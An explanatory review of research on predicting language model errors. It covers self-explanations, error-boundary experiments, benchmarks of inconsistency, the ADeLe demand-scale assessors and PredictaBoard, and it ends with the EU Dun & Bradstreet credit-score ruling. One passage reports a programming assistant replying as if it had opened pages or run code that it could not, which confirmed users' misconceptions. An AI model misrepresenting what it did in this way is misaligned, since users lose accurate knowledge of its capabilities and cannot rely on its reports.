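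In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a random number function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently misled it about the range. Someone who knew this could predict the same error in other programs with misleading names.

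Researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behaviour. Five other models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the explanations and predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The explanations gave none of the five any advantage over reading the original exchange.

Next, the researchers trained the two models on tens of thousands of reports from their investigations. The new explanations confidently named specific causes but were often wrong. They helped the weaker predictors, which had little else to rely on, but made the stronger ones less accurate. The stronger predictors could already judge many of the edits from the exchange itself, and wrong explanations misled them. If the evaluation had used only weak predictors, the training would have appeared to work.

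Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A question about heart disease has about a dozen features, and a good explanation only has to identify the ones that matter, while a conversation can contain hundreds of details that might have caused a strange reply.

Training worked better when the model only had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which judged how the same edits would affect them. The researchers point out that anyone who can run the model could try the edit instead. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could alert a user to a cause she hadn't thought of, but training models to give such explanations had mixed results.

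Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help with these predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had used to detect whether a model recognized a test. The tools' output usually described both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour being predicted. But the autoencoders' output included an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

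Readers still have to decide whether a model's answer is right, even when its self-explanation is good. Qwen 3 32B, whose explanations scored well in Mayne and colleagues' study, was correct on only 55.1% of the questions with known answers. If the model's stated reasons are accurate, a doctor could compare them with what she knows about the disease, as doctors did with the asthma rule.

A model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. Mayne and colleagues asked all 18 models they tested to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations given with high confidence raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, and those given with low confidence raised it by 4.5. But the models' answers were correct 57.3% of the time when confidence was high, 58.1% when it was medium, and 67.8% in the few cases when it was low.

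## People's guesses about where language models fail

People who use a language model every day form a view of what it can do, even if they never read its explanations. They see it get some questions right and others wrong, and use this to guess how it will do on the next one. Their guesses can be good only if the model's errors follow a pattern they can recognize and they find out about enough errors to learn that pattern.

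### Errors that follow a simple rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how the pattern of a model's errors affects people who use its advice. A user relies on the features she can see to guess the model's error boundary, the line between what it gets right and what it gets wrong. Her guess may be wrong, partly because she and the model often have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her medicine, while the model has only the health records.

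An error boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it, such as "the model is wrong about young patients with low blood pressure". It is stochastic if the description holds only some of the time.

The researchers tested the effect of both properties with a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI system called Marvin gave a verdict on each object. The worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

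In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more money on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those too, but later accepted its verdict on another small red circle. She worked out only after this that colour made no difference.

Partial knowledge like hers can lead to large losses. Suppose 80 objects are split equally between two sizes, two shapes and two colours, so Marvin is wrong about 20 of them.

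| Worker overrides Marvin on | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small circles | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
| All small objects | 40 | 0 | $1.60 |
| Small red circles only | 60 | 10 | $0.80 |
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | −$0.80 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |

If Marvin were instead wrong about 20 randomly chosen objects, it would be just as accurate, but nobody could tell which verdicts to reject. The best policy would be to override it every time, which would earn nothing.

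In the experiments, workers earned more when one short rule described Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when there were two (red squares and small circles). They earned less when the objects had more visible features. They could still learn a rule when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects it described, as long as Marvin was always right about the others. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the others, only about half the workers chose the best action, and they hardly improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models can produce different results for their users, and that a developer may do better to choose a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to learn.

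Each version of the game had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. This may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and failed. Workers also found out immediately whether each choice was right, which made the game easier.

Chatbot users often don't get feedback that would correct their wrong guesses about what the model can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that could only read and write text. In 450 of 11,429 conversations, the user wrote as if the assistant could do something else, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier session. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these. Sometimes it replied as if it had complied,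 which would tend to confirm the user's mistake.

### Generalizing from one answer

A language model's user also has more to learn than Marvin's partners did, because she can ask the model about anything. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude about a model from a single answer. Their human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

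In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, including MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from mathematics to law.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers didn't change people's estimates. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy learns little about how well the model does arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly asked about those. Over several rounds they collected 18,972 responses, retraining BERT as they went.

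People generalized in fairly consistent ways. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether people would change their estimates, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on whether the model's first answer was right. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For instance, people tend to doubt a model on a hard chemistry question if it fails an easy question about colours, but a correct answer about colours makes little difference.

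These habits may work well for judging other people, but they can fail with language models. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity called the marginal propensity to consume, but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of three football players who swapped positions, but failed a slightly different version of the question. In both cases, the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

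### How a better model could do worse

Ordinary tests fix the questions in advance. Vafa and colleagues instead define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. This share depends on the model, because people ask it the questions they expect it to get right.

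Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. If she then gives the first model ten arithmetic questions and the second ten questions on each of the three subjects, the first gets all ten right and the second gets 20 out of 30.

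To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. A right answer scores b, the person's confidence that the model will be right. A wrong answer scores α(1 − b), where α sets how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest possible score for that model. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who has to be 99% sure.

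| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the lower threshold and worst at the higher one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which makes them perform worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

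The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The differences in the last column are tiny, and they come from 500 pairs of questions. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. Dividing by the highest possible score also means that a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than a weak model's, but not that a cautious user would have encountered more of them.

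### Hard questions right, easy ones wrong

People usually expect a model that can do a hard task to also do easier versions of it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The study used five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about cities, and rated each item's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe", for example, has a difficulty of 18.

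The models did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But users still had to check the answers at almost every level of difficulty, including low ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, although it was nearly perfect on easy science questions. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, yet one might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed when asked "3913 + 92 =".

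The researchers tried 15 natural phrasings of each kind of request. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to the wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. People checking the answers to difficult questions often missed these errors, which makes it harder to learn where the models fail.

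Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and those models are also old now.

In more recent measurements, people and models still struggle with different things. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese school exams by students' average marks and by the marks of eight models. The correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.14 to 0.35, and none was significant. Mathematics was the hardest exam for students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. With only 18 exams, the comparison could easily miss a modest correlation, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

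A model's accuracy may depend more on how familiar the topic is than on how difficult the question is. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered 60% of beginner questions and 48% of expert questions correctly on a French trivia test. On their six worst topics, however, they scored close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder. Choosing the worst topics guarantees low scores, so this is weak evidence about topics in general. If the pattern holds, a user who sees a model fail an easy question on an obscure subject has good reason to distrust it on the whole subject.

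Experience with one model may not carry over to another. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 image questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of these correctly, and only two of the rest were missed by nine or more models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the best model overall and ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but it trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception.

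### Right once, wrong the next time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

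The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly on every try. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, and the best of them passed 92.4%. The five models could solve every family when given several chances, so their failures came from inconsistency.

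These figures probably overstate how often the best models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

Even so, inconsistency of this kind limits how well anyone can predict a model. A user generalizes from one question to others that look the same to her. If the model gets a share p of those questions right, her best strategy is to predict the more common result every time, which will be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If p is 97%, she can be right 97% of the time by always expecting success, but she will anticipate none of the model's errors.

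More experience with a model helps someone predict its errors only if it reveals a difference they had missed between the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If the model gives different answers to exactly the same question, there is no difference to find. An automated assessor that predicts the model's success has the same problem, and can at best estimate how likely an error is.

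The best models' errors in Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in certain families of prompts, though, so a user could learn to be careful with those. If a model answered correctly 97% of the time and its errors were scattered at random, it would get all sixteen answers right (four tries at each of four prompts) in only 61% of families. The best models did so in a much larger share of families.

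Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam; 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. But 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so errors were only about twice as likely on prompts with an image. That is a reason to check answers about images more carefully, though the best models still get most of them right.

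Rewording doesn't affect every kind of answer. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people and nine models on questions about values. People gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time, one model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. A user could therefore expect rewording to change a model's stated opinions less often than a person's. These questions have no correct answer, so the result provides little evidence about errors.

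### Teaching people a model's weaknesses

If users can't easily discover a model's errors themselves, they could be taught the patterns in those errors. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and questions from MMLU. After the lessons, people working with the model answered no more questions correctly than before. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

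They first asked whether there was anything to teach. A useful pattern should account for many of the model's errors and should describe questions that it often gets wrong. They measure this with two ratios:

coverage = errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A description like "complex problems" may have high coverage but a low error ratio, because the model also gets many complex problems right. Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong. They grouped MMLU questions by subject, and school mathematics problems from the MathCAMPS dataset by the skill each requires.

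| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Teachable patterns therefore existed, but the better model had fewer of them. In the first row, every mathematics subject qualified, so the lesson is not to use GPT-3.5 Turbo for mathematics. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still be unprepared for almost 89% of its errors on these problems. Other groupings might reveal more patterns. A lower threshold would make sense where mistakes are dangerous, but users would then have to reject more correct answers.

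Next, the researchers tested whether automatic methods could find the patterns they already knew about. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched these patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method Mozannar and colleagues used scored 3.25 at best. Descriptions rated 3 often leave out important details, so poor descriptions may have contributed to the failed lessons. Showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, with scores up to 4.47, though the results varied between models and subjects. The ratings don't penalize a method for inventing false patterns.

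Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment but measured success differently. Twenty participants looked at 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

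The two experiments measured different things. Stringham and colleagues' measure is closer to the ability to reason about errors, while team accuracy also depends on whether the user has a better alternative to the model's answer. A person who correctly rejects the model's answer to a hard exam question still has to answer it herself, and she may do no better. Marvin's partners could press a button for the right answer, so what they learned about Marvin's errors was worth money.

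The new result is encouraging but needs a larger test. No comparison group judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers produced many careless or confused responses. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the rest.

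The lessons also made people worse on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, which the descriptions mentioned, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. There were only 20 questions, so the figure for each subject rests on very few, but the results suggest that knowing a pattern and recognizing when it applies are separate skills.

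What users correctly learn about one model's errors can be wrong for a newer model. A user who learned that GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak at mathematics would greatly underestimate Qwen3.5-27B, which got a perfect mark on the Vietnamese exam. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which replacing a model with a more accurate one made its users' decisions worse, because the new model made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. They suggest that developers train new versions to avoid errors on inputs that the previous version handled correctly.

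## Predicting a model's errors from the demands of the task

People learn where a language model fails from the few errors they happen to notice. An assessor is a separate system trained on thousands of the model's graded answers, and it can estimate whether the model will get a new question right before the model is given the question. Most assessors rely on patterns in the wording of questions, so they predict poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question, and users can't learn from them what makes the model likely to get a question wrong.

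In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to fix both problems with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method describes each question by the abilities and knowledge it demands, and uses a model's answers but not its internals. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that found models can fail easy questions even when they solve hard ones.

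### Rating a question

ADeLe rates every question on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
| --- | --- |
| General abilities | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
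| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere); volume (how long the task takes) |

Volume has its own scale because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though it takes no better arithmetic. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

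Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A written guide describes every level and gives three example questions. A logic puzzle about which As are Es may be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for modelling other minds. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3, and one in a thousand a level 4. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested these proportions on people.

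GPT-4o did the rating, and five of the researchers checked its work by rating samples of 50 questions for each scale and settling their larger disagreements in discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. People who know the scales less well than these researchers might agree less.

### Drawing a model's profile

The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted the share of questions a model got right at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. They left out any question rated higher on another scale so that, for instance, a failure caused by difficult physics would not count against the model's reading ability. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

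A model's ability, unlike its average score, shouldn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions on the natural science curve correctly. Its fitted curve passes through 50% at level 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. If the test repeated its level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a benchmark's demands can explain why the model scores badly. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It got 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, which demands levels 4 and 5. It also scored slightly lower on the science test GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%)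 because GPQA, though it demands less reasoning, requires more knowledge of natural and applied sciences.

Across the 15 models, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, quantities and modelling other minds. Someone using a small reasoning model therefore has more reason to doubt its facts than its logic.

### Combining abilities and demands

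The 2025 preprint of *General scales* illustrates prediction with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model meets the demands on three scales but is two levels short on the second, so the preprint predicts that it will fail because it lacks enough of the second ability.

A simple formula in the supplement to *General scales* turns each gap between ability a and demand d into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)):

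| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

These chances have to be combined into one. Their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 52%, so neither predicts failure. The preprint's prediction follows only if the weakest ability decides the outcome, which gives a 12% chance of success. That assumption makes sense if the question can't be solved without the second ability, but sometimes a model can compensate for a weakness, for example by remembering an answer it couldn't have worked out.

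If a change to the question lowered the second demand from 4 to 1, every ability would exceed its demand and the model should succeed.

When the researchers applied the formula to the real models, a compromise between the two kinds of average worked best. Their main assessor, however, is a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from one model's right and wrong answers which combinations of a question's 19 ratings lead to errors. It predicts better than the ability profile, which it doesn't use, but is harder for a person to read.

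### How well the predictions hold up

Zhou and colleagues judge an assessor by two measures. AUC shows how well it ranks the questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. It sorts the predictions into ten ranges (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average prediction in each range with the share of questions the model actually got right:

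ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of questions in range b, n is the total number, a_b is the share answered correctly and p_b is the average prediction. If an assessor predicts 90% for a group of questions and the model gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

An assessor needs both a low ECE and a high AUC. If a model is right 70% of the time, an assessor that predicts 70% for every question has an ECE of 0, but its AUC is only 0.5 because it doesn't separate risky questions from safe ones.

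The researchers compared their assessor with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they trained to predict success from a question's text, and with a random forest that used the average of numerical codes for the question's words. They also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained an assessor on that rating alone. The table shows AUC, with ECE in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models. Some baseline figures come from the preprint.

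| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Question text, read by Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Average of word codes | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.09) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than Llama at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though their probabilities were better calibrated. They were better at this when the researchers withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from training. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training and testing an assessor for one model also took only about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

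The single difficulty rating is a strong baseline. On new benchmarks, all 19 ratings together raised AUC by only 0.05 over the single rating. For two of the four DeepSeek models, the single rating did slightly better.

Predictions also lost more accuracy on new benchmarks for some models than for others. AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the training questions and a shortage of very hard ones. They expect a broader set to help, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The o1 result is probably more relevant because reasoning models now matter most to users.

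### What the assessor learns from

Some of the assessor's success comes from the way test questions are written. Using only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability, it still reached an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. It can learn, for example, that models do better on multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't help someone whose own questions are never multiple-choice. However, removing those three ratings lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on new benchmarks, so the other 16 contain most of the same information and more.

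GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models tested, both when it rated the questions itself and when DeepSeek-V3 rated them. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its predictability therefore probably doesn't come only from rating questions as hard when it was likely to get them wrong itself. Ratings from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced somewhat worse predictions.

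The test questions were also cleaner than most real ones. The researchers kept only text questions with an objective answer, removed those that GPT-4o judged badly flawed, and then removed about 12% of the remainder because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These filters would have been especially likely to remove the vague or disputed questions a user might ask.

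Two wordings of the same question usually get the same ratings, so this kind of assessor can't predict that a model will answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. Its predictions are also estimates learned from examples, so they aren't guaranteed, unlike the accuracy bounds that researchers have proved from the weights of very small networks.

A person could use a simpler version of the method. An assessor with only six of the ratings reached an AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. Logistic regression on all 19 ratings, whose coefficients anyone can read, scored 0.80 and 0.71. The supplement suggests that ability profiles may help people predict a model's success more reliably, but the study didn't ask anyone to make predictions from a profile. People's own predictions have been poor, so this would be worth testing.

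### Declining risky questions

An assessor is useful only if someone acts on its predictions. The simplest way to do so is to set a minimum probability of success. If the assessor's prediction for a question is below that minimum, the model declines the question or passes it to a person or a stronger model. Its remaining answers are more reliable, but it answers fewer questions.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The assessor predicts a 95% chance of success for 40 questions, 80% for 20, 50% for 20 and 30% for the last 20, and all these probabilities are accurate.

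| Minimum predicted chance | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% | 6 |
| 80% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% | 16 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 32 |

This made-up assessor has an AUC of 0.83, about what the ratings-based assessor achieved on familiar tasks. Even with predictions that good, lowering the error rate to 5% means leaving 60 questions unanswered, including 32 that the model would have answered correctly.

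Calibration matters here because the user sets the cutoff using the stated probabilities. If the model were right on only 80% of the questions marked 95%, a user who wanted one error in twenty would get one in five, and couldn't tell until someone checked the answers.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turns this trade-off into a benchmark. It scores a language model and an assessor as a pair, by the share of questions they can keep while holding errors to 5%, 10% or 20%. The pair in the table would score 40%, 60% and 80%. A second model might be right 80% of the time but err at random, so that no assessor could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It could keep every question at the 20% limit but none at the stricter limits. The model in the table, though less accurate overall, is therefore the better choice for anyone who can't accept more than one error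 in ten.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and the other performs better overall but fails at random. They consider the first safer because a person can take over at night. In an assembly-line game run by Bansal and colleagues, people earned more when the AI's errors followed a simple rule, which also supports preferring a system with predictable errors.

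Scoring the model and its assessor together also avoids rewarding useless models. An assessor could perfectly predict the results of a model that always fails, so it would rank highly if assessors were ranked alone. PredictaBoard measures accuracy only on the questions the assessor does not reject, and a model that always fails would score zero on them.

The benchmark includes results for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Researchers can train assessors on part of these results and then test them on unfamiliar questions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The assessors may use the model's internal activity as it processes a question, but not its answer. This lets researchers avoid running the model on questions it is likely to get wrong, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from affecting the assessor's prediction.

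Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor may make people trust the accepted answers too much. At an error rate of 5%, one in twenty of the answers the assessor has marked as safe is still wrong.

### Predicting correctness without predicting the answer

An assessor estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right, but doesn't predict the answer itself. Suppose a nurse asks a model for a drug dose and the assessor gives the answer a 70% chance of being right. The nurse knows to check the answer, but not whether a mistake would be a slightly low dose, a dangerous overdose or a refusal to answer. Two questions with the same risk of error can therefore call for very different amounts of caution.

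Simulation tests have the opposite gap, since they give full marks for correctly predicting a wrong answer, even if the user doesn't realize it is wrong. If a question has only two possible answers and the user knows which is correct, predicting the model's answer is the same as predicting whether it will be right, but users usually ask because they don't know the correct answer.

ADeLe also partly helps users predict how a model responds to changed inputs, because its ratings show which changes to a question should make success more or less likely. A user might lower the demand on attention by removing irrelevant material from a long document, or the demand on knowledge by supplying a formula. But she could not use the ratings to predict which of two job applicants the model would select, or how its choice would change if one of them were older. The assessor predicts whether an answer will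 be correct, and these questions may have no objectively correct answer.

In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's authors looks forward to extending the method to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. That could bring the method closer to predicting behaviour, though raters would need new scales and an agreed way to mark the results.

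### New models and longer tasks

A question's ratings can be reused for any model, but each new model has to answer the questions before it can have its own profile or assessor. The supplement describes a shorter set of 6,179 questions that produces similar profiles with less work.

Stronger models are also a problem because the current scales stop at 5+. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, and some of the models' estimated abilities lie above 5, where the scales have no separate levels. Those estimates come from extending a curve fitted on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, offers the same 16,108 questions and 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues plan for higher levels, but these will need harder questions and a rater that can recognize what makes them hard.

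Agents that act over many steps are even harder to predict. An agent with a 97% chance of completing each step correctly has only a 54% chance of completing twenty in a row, assuming that errors are independent and never corrected. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and recover, or one bad step may ruin those that follow. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work from 2024 that concluded that one software-engineering agent's failures were not reliably predictable.

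ADeLe rates the demands of questions that are fully stated before the model starts. An agent asked to fix a program may need only basic knowledge, or it may run into an obscure fault three files later, and nobody can tell which from the original request. An assessor could rate each step as it comes up, but by then the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message because of an earlier mistake.

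## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit scores

Someone who loses a contract because of her credit score usually can't read the scoring model, run it on other inputs or look up its past errors. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this requirement and suggested that a company may meet it by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to the first half of algorithmic transparency, predicting how a model responds to changed inputs.

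### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its logic. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had told her too little. The company had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". She couldn't predict anything from this, because she didn't know what value the company assigned to her age or her address.

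The company disclosed nothing more after the judgment became final, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. CK then went to the city's administrative court. In its request for a CJEU ruling, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) noted that the company claimed to have rated CK's creditworthiness as especially high. The court thought this information was very probably false, because an operator that saw such a rating would hardly have refused her a €10 contract. Anyone who believed the information would have concluded that a person with CK's data passes the check.

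### What the expert wanted

The Vienna court had to specify what the company must hand over, so it appointed a university professor as an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive the data about her that went into the score, a simple mathematical formula that produces the score, and the number the company had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to learn which ranges of data receive the same number, and at what point her own data would have received the next higher or lower one. With those thresholds, she could have worked out the effect of small changes without studying the whole formula.

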